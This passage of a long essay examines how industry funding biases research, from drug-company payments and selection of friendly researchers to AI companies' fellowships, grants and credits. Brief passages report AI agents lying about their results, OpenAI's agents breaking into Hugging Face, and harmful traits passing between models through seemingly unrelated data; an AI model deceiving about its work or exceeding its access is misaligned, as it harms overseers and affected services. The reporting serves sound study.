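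Prescribing returned to its earlier level within about a year. This fits repeated exposure, since doctors would gradually forget the visits as they would an advertisement, although gratitude can fade too. Agha and Zeltzer found that the first payment they observed had, if anything, a slightly smaller effect than later ones. If the visits mainly taught doctors new facts, the first should have had the largest effect. The percentage increase in prescribing was almost the same for a typical speaking or consulting payment, worth more than $2,000, as for a typical meal, worth $13.

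Researchers have not fully separated the effect of the meal from that of the conversation that came with it, because Open Payments records the price of the food and the name of the drug but not what the representative said. At least for small payments, familiarity and repeated exposure seem to fit the evidence better than a sense of debt. Influence through familiarity is also harder for doctors to notice in themselves, and harder to set aside by choice than an urge to repay a favour.

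### Whether patients benefit

Defenders of these visits say they spread knowledge. Medical evidence changes quickly, and busy doctors may first hear about a new treatment from a sales representative. One of Sismondo's interviewees said doctors who refused to attend promotional events were usually the least informed about new products. If this is right, a rise in prescribing could be good for patients.

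For a long time, few researchers checked whether payments to doctors affected patients' health. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a review of 19 studies published up to July 2016, found none that had measured it. Later researchers have looked for improvements and mostly found none. Carey, Lieber and Miller rated the drugs in three classes by how well they had worked in clinical trials. After a payment, the drugs doctors chose were on average no better or worse, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out more than a tiny decline in effectiveness.

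Blood thinners are a harder test because they prevent strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding. A well-informed doctor would prescribe more of them to patients who stood to gain and fewer to patients likely to bleed. Agha and Zeltzer found that a meal raised prescribing by about 1.7% in both groups, so the doctors did not become better at choosing whom to treat. Some of the extra prescriptions probably helped, since only about half of the patients who should receive a blood thinner under treatment guidelines get one.

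Carey, Daly and Li examined whether the payments reduced deaths among cancer patients. If the payments had led doctors to give patients the benefits that new cancer drugs had shown in trials, the death rate within a year should have fallen by about 2 percentage points. The researchers found no fall and could rule out one larger than about 0.74 points. Doctors had also started to treat patients who were less likely to die, which should have lowered the death rate by itself. Longer-term benefits remain possible.

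So the educational defence has little support as a general claim, and the denosumab result shows that payments can accompany worse care. But on average, the doctors who accepted lunches did not start giving their patients obviously inferior drugs, so the evidence does not support the most hostile view either.

### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

Like gifts to doctors, API credits and early access are modest, usually come in kind, and bring the recipient into contact with the company's product and staff. They also confer status. One of Sismondo's interviewees, a doctor in private practice, was thrilled to sit in a room with the researchers whose papers he read, and an invitation to try an unreleased model may have a similar appeal. If the medical evidence applies to AI companies, capping the value of such gifts would not remove their influence.

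But API credits give researchers what they need to test a model, whereas a meal does not help a doctor find out whether a drug works. The nearest medical equivalent is the free drug sample, which Open Payments does not record. Credits might therefore make a researcher both more favourable to a company and better able to expose its faults. The research on meals cannot show which effect would be stronger.

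Ambassadors more closely resemble local speakers, since both are enthusiasts who address their peers with company materials. Anthropic wants "honest voices", but drug companies also want speakers who seem sincere, so ambassadors' sincerity is poor evidence of their independence.

Community ambassadors differ from medicine's paid opinion leaders mainly in money and control. They receive no salary, and nothing public suggests that AI companies forbid them to change a slide. But a programme's published terms might not show how much control the company has in practice. *Pharmaceutical industry use of key opinion leaders to market prescription opioids*, a review of companies' internal documents, quotes a contract in which the drug company Cephalon told a speaker that he was "not obligated or expected" to give any promotional message. The reviewers found that such contracts sometimes conflicted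 with the companies' training material.

Like a drug company's advisory board, the OpenAI Forum brings experts together and lets the company build relationships with them. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because OpenAI used the members' expertise when it ran the risk tests they had helped to build.

Some outsiders accept benefits from several AI companies and might argue, as some doctors do about drug companies, that the influences cancel out. Keetley, Zakaria and colleagues (2026), in *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?*, tested this with 2,460 cancer doctors. For one class of drugs, about a third had received payments related to all three competing products. These doctors chose the least-used of the three for 3.3% of prescriptions, against 0.1% among unpaid doctors. This simple comparison is open to the same doubts about targeting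 as the study of meals, but it gives no support to the idea that rival payments cancel out. Keetley and colleagues also cite more encouraging research on committees that advise the US drug regulator, where members with ties to one company seemed biased and members with ties to several competitors seemed less so. Even if that held for AI, it would help mainly with judgements between companies. On a question such as regulation, where the companies may want the same thing, ties to several of them could all bias an outsider the same way.

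Prescribing is also a different kind of act from publishing criticism. Doctors prescribe many times a day, and a small nudge can tip a routine choice between similar drugs. The closest parallel in AI is a developer choosing between Claude and ChatGPT for a new project, and the medical findings probably apply quite well there. Publishing a serious criticism is rare and deliberate, and it can damage the author's reputation, so a 5% change in prescribing is no basis for predicting a 5% change in criticism. The effect might be close to zero for someone with firm views, or much larger for someone who was already unsure whether to speak.

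Prescribing is also much easier to count than criticism. Carey, Lieber and Miller could record a zero for every month in which a doctor prescribed none of a drug, because Medicare would have paid for any that a patient in their sample collected. They also had the date and value of almost every payment. AI companies publish no comparable list of who received credits or early access, and when. Even with such a list, a month without criticism could mean either that a member found no fault or that she kept quiet about one.

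## How funding chosen researchers can bias a field without biasing any study

Studies of payments to doctors test whether money changes the person who receives it. A company can instead fund researchers who already suit it, which the philosophers of science Holman and Bruner call industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). This can move a whole field towards the company's preferred answer even if every study in it is honest. Comparing the same person before and after a payment is the best way to measure the effect of buying a doctor lunch, but it would not detect this kind of bias.

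### The heart-rhythm drugs

In the 1970s many cardiologists hoped that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent deaths from heart disease. Bernard Lown, a Harvard professor, proposed the idea cautiously in 1979, warning that the drugs sometimes made irregular heartbeats worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. The Harvard group treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by whether patients died.

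Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by whether it suppressed irregular beats. This was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Measuring it took days or weeks, while a study of survival took years and cost far more. Experts disagreed in good faith about which approach was right.

Drug companies looking for academic partners approached researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When manufacturers organised a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate these drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring cardiac deaths was "unreasonably expensive", and another that Lown's system for grading patients' risk was unsuitable for research. Researchers with other views attended but did not present. During the 1980s, suppressing irregular beats became the usual test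 of a drug, even in studies that no company had paid for.

The companies could decline to fund their critics rather than fight them. They funded Winkle at first, but cancelled his contracts after he found that the drugs could have deadly side effects and began testing them more rigorously. Researchers who still viewed the drugs favourably kept their funding, published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels.

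In 1989 a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate, from Thomas Moore's 1995 book on the case, that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner accept that conflicts of interest existed but argue that selection was the main cause of the disaster. Morganroth recommended the same research methods in 1978, before working with the companies, as he did in 1986, and many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. This is good evidence that money did not create Morganroth's views, but weaker evidence that it had no effect on them, because what happened to Winkle showed what a researcher could lose by changing his mind. These influences cannot be separated using the history alone, so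 Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which receiving money never affects what a researcher believes or how she works.

### How the simulation works

The model is based on one by the philosopher Kevin Zollman of how scientists learn from one another. In this version, 20 simulated researchers repeatedly choose between giving patients a drug and giving no treatment. In truth, 50% of patients do well without the drug and 45% with it. In each round, every researcher tries the option she currently thinks is better on several patients, then shares the number of successes with the colleagues she is connected to.

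Weatherall (2025), in *Introduction to Network Epistemology*, sets out the rule by which researchers in models of this kind revise their beliefs. A researcher's belief about a treatment consists of two numbers, a and b, which are roughly her running totals of successes and failures. Her estimate of the treatment's success rate is a / (a + b). When she learns of n new trials, of which k succeeded, she updates the totals:

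a becomes a + k, and b becomes b + (n − k).

Two of the three changes Holman and Bruner made to Zollman's model let researchers differ in output, from 50 to 100 trials a round, and in method. Two researchers can now give the same drug to similar patients and record different success rates, for example if one counts steady heartbeats and the other counts survivors. The model draws each researcher's recorded rate for a treatment from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the true rate, and a wider distribution represents more diverse methods.

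Their third change was to add turnover. In each round there is a 2% chance that a newcomer replaces one researcher. The newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, and the probability of copying a particular researcher is proportional to her output. Someone who runs 150 trials a round is therefore three times as likely to be copied as someone who runs 50.

The company funds every researcher whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin. With a margin of 3 percentage points, it funds anyone whose recorded success rate for the drug is above 48%. The money pays for 20 extra trials a round in some runs and 100 in others.

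An invented example shows how those extra trials can change a colleague's mind. A researcher starts with a = 2 and b = 2 for the drug, and believes that half of patients do well without it. Two colleagues each report 50 trials of the drug. One colleague's method records 34% successes and the other's records 56%, for a total of 45 successes in 100 trials. Her totals become 47 and 57, her estimate is about 45%, and she decides against the drug. If the company then pays the second colleague to run 100 more trials, the two report 101 successes in 200, her totals become 103 and 101, and her estimate rises to 50.5%. She now prefers the drug, although neither colleague has changed methods and she has followed the same rule throughout.

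In Holman and Bruner's simulations, company funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. This held whether researchers had many contacts or few. Diverse methods caused some loss of accuracy even without the company, because some researchers' methods favoured the drug by chance, so only the additional loss is due to the funding. When everyone used the same method, industrial selection did not occur, because the company could not pick out researchers with more favourable methods.

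### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers shows the effect on a whole field. A product causes a real harm, and 100 researchers study it. Fifty use a method that detects the harm 80% of the time, and 50 use a weaker method that detects it 30% of the time. If each runs one study, 55 of the 100 studies report harm. A company then pays 20 users of the weaker method to run four studies each.

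| Researchers | Number | Studies each | Total studies | Studies reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger method | 50 | 1 | 50 | 40 |
| Weaker method, no company money | 30 | 1 | 30 | 9 |
| Weaker method, company money | 20 | 4 | 80 | 24 |
| All | 100 | | 160 | 73 |

The share of studies reporting harm has fallen from 55% to about 46%. Someone who counted studies would have found a majority reporting harm before the grants and a minority afterwards, although nobody altered a result. The company's choice of researchers caused the whole change. If it had drawn the 20 names at random, it would on average have picked ten users of each method, and the share would have stayed at 55%.

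The weaker method now accounts for 110 of the 160 studies, so about 69% of newcomers would adopt it if they copied methods in proportion to output. If these newcomers eventually replaced the whole field and ran one study each, about 46% of studies would still report harm, even if the company had stopped funding researchers. If the company instead funded another 20 users of the weaker method on the same terms, the share would fall to about 40%.

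A reader could undo the effect by sorting the studies by method, since studies using the stronger method still find harm 80% of the time. But she would have to know which method was stronger, and experts disagreed about that in the heart-drug case.

### Industrial distraction

A company can choose researchers for the questions they ask as well as their methods. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, describe how companies fund and publicise accurate research that draws attention away from the harm their products do. Most commonly, this research is about other causes of the same harm.

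The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds funded research this way in the 1970s and 1980s. According to History News Network, it spent more than $45 million on research into the causes of cancer and other degenerative diseases, some of it at Harvard and Yale. The studies covered environmental toxins, genetics, stress and personality. A scientist could do valuable work with this money, since smoking is not the only cause of cancer. But the research also gave people other explanations for diseases that cigarettes were causing.

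O'Connor and Freeborn use an example based on Coca-Cola's funding of research on exercise and obesity to show why such funding can influence even someone who reasons perfectly. A person thinks there is a 60% chance that sugary drinks cause obesity to rise and a 40% chance that inactivity does. She puts the chance that obesity rises at 10% if neither is a cause, 80% if one is, and 90% if both are. When she learns that obesity has risen, she should raise her estimates to 77% for drinks and 52% for inactivity. If good research then convinces her that inactivity is a cause, her estimate for drinks should fall to 63%, even though she has learned nothing new about drinks, because inactivity now explains some of the rise.

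Her reasoning is sound, and she has learned something true about inactivity. The problem, O'Connor and Freeborn argue, is that the company supplies too much evidence about one cause and too little about the other, and often picks a cause the public was not thinking about. The effect in the example is modest, since 63% is still higher than the 60% she started with. But a government might tax soft drinks at 77% confidence and hesitate at 63%.

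Companies that want to distract from one cause of a problem often do so by choosing researchers who already study another. Coca-Cola promoted academics who were already sympathetic to its message about exercise. The topics that AI companies suggest to the researchers they fund could have a similar effect.

### When selection fails

Industrial selection depends on whether the company can tell which researchers will produce results it likes. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the company knows every researcher's recorded success rate exactly. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that nobody has this knowledge in real life, not even the researchers, and suspected that this assumption explained the simulation's result.

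They therefore simulated a company that knows nothing at first and learns by trial which of 100 scientists tend to produce results it likes. Contrary to their expectations, the company still pulled the community away from the truth. When methods varied widely, it could even lead scientists to agree on the wrong answer. To do this, the company had to keep choosing scientists at random half the time, because a scientist's first few results are a poor guide to later ones. Without any random choices, it failed.

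Real companies know less than the company in Holman and Bruner's model, but more than a company that starts with no information. The makers of the heart drugs could read Morganroth's published methods, and they dropped Winkle when his findings became unwelcome. Selection would fail completely only if a researcher's past work gave no clue to her future results, because the company would then in effect be choosing at random. The second simulation also gives the company an unusual advantage, because the simulated scientists learn only from funded studies. When the company is the only funder, it controls all the new evidence.

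Large independent funding can weaken this selection effect, but only if it does not reward researchers for company-funded work. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model that supported productive researchers. When the agency counted company-funded trials toward productivity, it disproportionately supported people with company-friendly methods and made the community less accurate. The community became significantly more accurate when the agency ignored those trials. In the heart-drug case, many company-funded researchers also held public grants.

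The worked illustration gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. Suppose the company still funds its 20 researchers, and a public agency pays for three extra studies by each researcher it supports.

| Whom the agency supports | Extra studies | Studies reporting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 73 of 160 (46%) |
| The 20 most productive researchers | 60 | 91 of 220 (41%) |
| 20 researchers drawn at random | 60 | 106 of 220 (48%) |
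| All 100 researchers | 300 | 238 of 460 (52%) |
| 20 users of the stronger method | 60 | 121 of 220 (55%) |

Supporting researchers who use the stronger method brings the share back to 55%, but the agency would have to know which method was stronger. A lottery doesn't require that knowledge. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto found that random funding counteracted selection in their simulations, and they suggest exploring lotteries among proposals that have passed a quality check. In the illustration, a lottery with the same budget as the company's recovers only a small part of the loss. Funding everyone recovers more but costs five times as much.

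Shared standards of method also limit the effect of selection, because they leave the company fewer differences between researchers to exploit. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending pharmaceutical science*, argues that the rules for approving new drugs protect research from companies in this way. But this protection depends on the standard being sound. The manufacturers' conference helped make the weaker test of heart drugs the normal one, and if the field had required everyone to use that test, the mistake would have been harder to discover.

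Holman and Bruner also assume that researchers take one another's results at face value and that newcomers copy productive colleagues rather than accurate ones. Real scientists sometimes distrust a method or run a decisive trial, as cardiologists eventually did. Either can correct a biased field, but in the heart-drug case the correction came too late for many patients.

The results of simulations like this can depend heavily on the settings chosen. Zollman found that scientists can do better when they communicate less, but Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found this benefit only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and a very small difference between the options. Holman and Bruner report results for only a few levels of funding in communities of 20, so their work shows how selection could bias a field but doesn't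 establish how often this happens.

There is some reason, though, to expect the bias from industrial selection to persist as researchers collect more data. In Zollman's model, a community goes wrong through an unlucky run of results, which more trials would usually correct. But a method that makes a drug look better than it is will keep doing so however many patients a researcher treats, and a larger study may only make her colleagues more confident in the wrong answer.

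### Why honesty does not solve the problem

All 100 researchers in the worked illustration are honest, yet the share of studies reporting harm still falls. Defending scientists' integrity therefore doesn't rule out bias across a field, but scientists with industry ties often answer suspicion this way. Holman and Bruner quote three who called such distrust "completely irrational", arguing that scientists in companies and universities have the same training and ethics. The three may be right about the ethics.

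A funded researcher can truthfully say that she would have reached the same conclusion without the money. But the money changed how many studies like hers the field contains, and she cannot discover that by examining her own conduct. Zócalo Public Square describes Harvard nutrition researchers who said the sugar industry's money had made no difference to their research. The industry had approached them because they already believed that fat was dangerous and sugar was not. Their statement could be true, and the industry could still have increased the amount of research favorable to it.

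Holman and Bruner argue that the usual safeguards for funded research, such as guidelines recommending freedom to publish, protection for whistle-blowers and independent oversight, would not prevent selection either, even if everyone followed them perfectly. In the heart-drug case there was no misconduct to report, dissenters attended the conferences, and a regulator oversaw the process. Readers would have learned from disclosure who paid for Morganroth's studies, but not which studies of survival were missing because no company would pay for them.

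Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite several reviews of drug trials that fit this account. The reviews found that company-sponsored trials favour the sponsor more often than independent trials do, even though they score as well or better on standard quality checks. Selection could produce this pattern, but so could decisions by individual researchers, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one or leaving a bad result unpublished. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what methods the funded researchers used before they were funded and which researchers the company passed over.

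## Fellowships, grants and free credits from AI companies

AI companies can wait for researchers to apply, whereas the makers of heart drugs had to look for researchers who suited them. OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health in December 2025 and received more than 1,000 proposals (*Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, 2025). A funder with that much choice can shape a field by picking the proposals it likes best. Companies usually announce which applicants won grants, but outsiders rarely learn which were rejected.

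### What fellows receive

Anthropic and OpenAI run very similar fellowships in AI safety. Anthropic's stipend and computing budget come to about $125,000 per fellow over four months. OpenAI pays the same weekly stipend and offers about the same amount of computing, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*. Both companies work with Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, California, which provides desks for fellows and deals with applicants.

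Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, pays other institutions to employ its academic fellows. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Google DeepMind Fellowship in Genomics and AI* describes a single post at the institute, a British genome research centre. A fellow working on genomics is unlikely to study Google. DeepMind's safety researchers also mentor fellows at MATS, a separate training programme. One list of suggested projects there includes finding out why AI agents lie about their results.

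| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Google DeepMind fellowship at the Sanger Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | September 2026 to February 2027 | Three years |
| Pay | $3,850 a week (May and July 2026 groups) | $3,850 a week | Salary, amount not published |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | About $15,000 a month in credits | Research fund, amount not published |
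| Mentors | Anthropic researchers | OpenAI researchers | A university supervisor, with optional advice from DeepMind |
| Topic | One of the mentors' proposals | Safety research, with a list of priorities | A set challenge in genomics |
| Output | A public result, such as a paper | A paper, benchmark or dataset | Original research and outreach |
| Later hired by the company | Over 35% | First group still at work | No figure published |

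Anthropic's fellows have some say over their subject, because they choose among the mentors' proposals and then develop the project with their mentor. But someone who wanted to study Anthropic's lobbying would first need a mentor at Anthropic to take it on. OpenAI (2026) includes ethics and serious misuse among its priorities and leaves the list open, which at least formally gives applicants more choice. Neither company, in advertising its fellowships, says whether it has the right to block or edit a fellow's paper.

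Neither fellowship gives much inside access. Anthropic expects fellows to work mainly with open models and public interfaces, and OpenAI tells applicants they will not be able to use its internal systems. This weakens the main argument for bringing outsiders close to a company, which is that they can see what others can't. Fellows mostly gain time, computing power and advice from experienced researchers. One advantage of this limited access is that an outsider with a similar budget could repeat most of their experiments.

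The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* points out that OpenAI publicised the programme hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. OpenAI must have spent more than a few hours planning a programme with mentors, an office and an outside partner, even though the timing of the announcement looks like an attempt to change the subject.

### Training critics and hiring them

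A fellowship can bring someone into AI safety who would otherwise never have worked on it. Anthropic does not require its fellows to have a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience, and successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity.

Some of the fellows' work helps people outside the company examine models. One project produced free software that traces some of the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. Another found that a model can pass on its traits through data that seem unrelated to them. The fellows had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after careful filtering of the data, but only when both models had the same base model. The finding is a concern for any company that trains new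 models on the output of old ones.

Other projects have served Anthropic more directly. One fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and Anthropic made the method a key part of how it protects its own models.

Anthropic is open about using the programme to recruit. In its advertisement for the 2026 groups, it described suitable applicants as people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic" and said that strong performance might show they were a good fit. It also reported that over 40% of earlier fellows had received an offer. The more recent figure of 35% counts only fellows who joined, so it does not show that Anthropic has become less keen to hire. Anthropic also says that over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers and over 65% of all fellows so far have published work, though recent fellows have had less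 time to publish.

If the 35% applies to all 200 fellows, Anthropic has hired more than 70 of them. They may do more for safety as employees than they could have elsewhere, but they can no longer be independent critics of Anthropic. The company says it has helped many others find safety work at other organisations, but it doesn't give a number.

The programme's effect on the number of independent researchers depends on what the fellows would otherwise have done. Suppose that 80 of the 200 now do independent work. If 50 would have done so without the fellowship, the programme has added 30 independent researchers, even after Anthropic's hiring, but if 110 would have, it has removed 30. A programme open to newcomers is more likely to add independent researchers than one that recruits established critics.

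The prospect of a job could also affect fellows during the four months, because their mentors can influence whether they get an offer. This need not discourage them from finding dangerous behaviour in Claude, since Anthropic hires safety researchers to do that. A paper attacking the company's commercial decisions would be riskier for a fellow who hoped to stay.

Anthropic now also recruits from other disciplines. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertises four-month posts from January 2027 for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. The posts pay between $100,000 and $167,000, roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times the safety fellows' stipend. These fellows will have internal tools for testing models, and their main task is to evaluate and improve Claude's reasoning in their field. For example, a policy scholar might write exercises in cost-benefit analysis of regulation.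 Applicants must be excited about AI's potential to reason well in their discipline and already use Claude in their daily work.

This is advertised as a fixed-term contract position, and it is better judged as a job than as outside research. But many of the people who advise governments on AI come from these disciplines. A law professor who returns to her university in May 2027 will have a conflict of interest when she next writes about Anthropic, whatever she thinks of the company.

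### OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers

In September 2026 OpenAI offered $5 million of its own money, separately from the OpenAI Foundation, for research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. A single project could receive up to $1 million. OpenAI has a lot at stake in the findings. SmarterArticles (2026), in *The Experiment Already Running*, notes that the company had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers three weeks earlier. OpenAI also faces lawsuits, including one from the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The company denies their allegations.

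OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) lists ten criteria for choosing proposals, including whether people could trust a project's results "regardless of whether those findings are favorable to providers of AI products". This criterion could help, because a study's design largely determines whether it can detect harm. A survey asking teenagers what they liked about ChatGPT would be unlikely to reveal harm, while a study that followed their friendships for several months might.

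Another criterion is how well a project complements OpenAI's internal research agenda. If all ten criteria counted equally, this one and independence would each be worth a tenth of the score, but OpenAI has not published the weights. A panel of its own experts and advisers chooses the projects. OpenAI may also favor research involving ChatGPT, which has some value for scrutiny because it directs researchers to the funder's own product.

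SmarterArticles argues that OpenAI's call favours questions about how teenagers use AI and which safeguards help them. A more threatening question is whether a chatbot designed to hold users' attention can be safe for a 15-year-old at all. A proposal on that question would be eligible, since OpenAI invites work on the possible effects of AI and on policy, but it is harder to say whether the panel would fund it.

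SmarterArticles also objects that researchers would have only about four months before OpenAI wanted results. This complaint is weaker, because OpenAI requires an update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings only where appropriate, and applicants propose their own completion dates.

The terms on publication are more troubling. Grantees must send OpenAI a final report, but OpenAI only strongly encourages them to publish their findings. As SmarterArticles points out, this does not guarantee them the right to publish. Grantees may also have to sign a grant agreement, and the call does not include its terms. If a team found that ChatGPT made some teenagers lonelier and never wrote a paper about it, OpenAI would have the result and the public might not. OpenAI could have prevented this with almost no extra work by requiring every team to post its final report online.

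### Paying outsiders to test a company's policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published proposals for handling the economic effects of AI, then offered outsiders money to study them. OpenAI's scheme is small, with $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in API credits for 14 projects, announced in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). More than 400 people and organisations had responded to OpenAI's call, so about one in 30 succeeded. The winners include the Tax Foundation, which will study how to tax an economy with more AI in it, and the Abundance Institute, which will study how American states can meet data centres' demand for electricity.

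OpenAI wants these organisations to challenge its ideas as well as develop them, and several have their own reputations to protect. An average of about $71,000 in cash is unlikely to make any large policy institute dependent on OpenAI. But governments consult some of these groups on rules and taxes that could cost OpenAI far more than $2 million. The company has made similar grants to people who work with children. OpenAI's *EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant* (2026) offered €500,000 to charities and research organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

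Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund is a hundred times the size of OpenAI's total award for policy ideas. WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions* reported Anthropic's pledge in June 2026 of an initial $200 million for research on how AI affects jobs and the economy. The following month, Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) said that most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could support between 7 and 40 projects of that size. It will make no direct grants below $1 million and won't consider individuals applying on their own behalf.

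Anthropic made the change because it had run a programme of smaller grants for a year and found it hard to manage many of them at once. Large trials are also expensive, and a government deciding whether to pay displaced workers a guaranteed income would learn more from one good trial than from a dozen short papers. But a few institutions would receive most of the money, and each would lose a great deal if Anthropic did not renew its grant.

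The fund has five priorities: the use of AI in workplaces, retraining, income support, giving workers a share of the gains, and public investment. Some of the suggested research could hurt Anthropic's profits. Examples include comparisons of ways to raise money from AI, such as taxes on computing power, and pilots that pay local residents dividends from AI companies' gains.

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, who developed the theory of industrial distraction with Freeborn, has warned against the money. *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (O'Connor, 2026) asks how Anthropic's offer will harm the "funding-starved" social sciences. The theory suggests that excellent studies of how to help workers adjust to AI could make adjustment seem the natural response, while fewer people study whether companies should introduce the technology more slowly. The comparison with Coca-Cola is imperfect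 because Coca-Cola drew attention to another cause of obesity, whereas Anthropic says openly that AI may put people out of work and is paying for research on remedies.

In *How should social science think about AI?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2026) makes a related objection. He summarises a New York Times article he wrote with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, in which they argue that AI companies "are more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". Farrell also suspects that senior people at the companies know AI is unpopular and hope social scientists will help to make it acceptable. He offers no direct evidence of this motive, but the first argument does not depend on it. All five of Anthropic's priorities concern how society should adapt to AI. Anthropic also welcomes ambitious proposals on other subjects, and if it funded a large study of the case for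 slowing down, that would be good evidence against this criticism.

Sharing decisions with other funders can reduce one company's control. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (June 2026) announced up to $10 million for research on the dangers of many AI systems interacting. The company's partners include Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and a British government research agency. Google DeepMind still influenced the agenda. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* names three papers that inspired the funding call, and the first is by Google DeepMind.

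### Free credits

Free credits let researchers do work they could not otherwise afford and introduce them to a company's product. Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives scientists up to $20,000 of model use, mostly for research in biology and medicine. The credits last six months. Anthropic tells applicants that it cannot reply individually to those it rejects, so a rejected scientist who had criticised the company would not find out whether the criticism had counted against her.

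The programme has supported hundreds of projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*. Anthropic also offers 10,000 scientists an initial free period on a paid plan. OpenAI gives universities larger packages. Its NextGenAI programme provides $50 million in funding, computing and credits to 15 research institutions, an average of more than $3 million each (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

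Most of these scientists will use the models to study proteins or diseases and will have no reason to assess an AI company. Any effect on criticism is more likely to come through their universities. The Australian National University is one of four Australian institutions receiving credits through AI for Science, and its School of Computing is building Claude into new courses. Anthropic may not have required this in return, but once a department has designed its teaching around one company's product, changing supplier becomes harder, and more of its staff have a reason to want good relations with that company.

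Credits probably cost the company less than their stated value, because it supplies them from its own systems instead of buying them at the customer price. Two programmes that each announce "$1 million" may therefore cost their sponsors quite different amounts if one pays in cash and the other in credits. Credits also give the researcher less freedom, because she can spend them only on the sponsor's products, whereas cash could also pay for a rival's model or a research assistant.

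### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

An organisation can refuse all money from AI companies and still depend on their success. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, was one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

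Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies, though this is more a forecast than a description. The $40 billion is Berger's projection for giving to all causes, and only some of it would go to AI safety. The grant to Redwood is also not evidence that Redwood has softened its judgement of OpenAI.

But the future dependence could be large. Suppose a nonprofit gets 60% of its income from people whose wealth is in AI shares. If the shares lost half their value and those people cut their giving in proportion, the nonprofit would lose 30% of its income. The nonprofit would therefore have a financial interest in the industry's success, even though no AI company had chosen or paid it.

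A single critical report is unlikely to move share prices, so concern about them probably gives staff little reason to hold back any particular finding. The donors' choices may matter more. Employees of an AI company tend to share information, friends and a stake in its success, and they might favour organisations that want to make AI development safer over those that want to stop it. This could affect which groups grow even if the employees don't coordinate. Anthropic also matches its full-time employees' donations of shares. But its employees disagree about AI policy, and some may give to the company's harshest critics. It will be easier to judge which tendency is stronger if the companies go public and these donors start to give on a large scale.

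### What researchers have counted

Academics worried about company money long before the current programmes. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities and compared technology companies' methods with those of the tobacco industry. The most thorough recent count, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences.

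Estimates of the industry's presence vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* gives two of the highest estimates.

| What researchers counted | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science professors with at least some industry funding | 84% | Princeton CITP |
| Much-cited machine learning papers from 2018–19 with a company author or company funding | Nearly 80% | Princeton CITP |
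| Papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals, with an author who had financial ties to large technology companies | 59% | Gnewuch and Ruas |
| All papers at leading AI conferences, 2018–22, that acknowledge company funding | About 10% | Gnewuch and Ruas |

A professor who took one small grant years ago could count towards the first figure, even if no company paid for any of her recent papers. The last figure is a minimum, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge funding, and free credits and data may not be listed as funding. Papers by a company's own researchers could also count as unfunded, since those researchers may have no outside grant to acknowledge.

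The share of papers acknowledging company money rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may have been publishing more of their work outside conferences. Their data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and cover none of the programmes described here.

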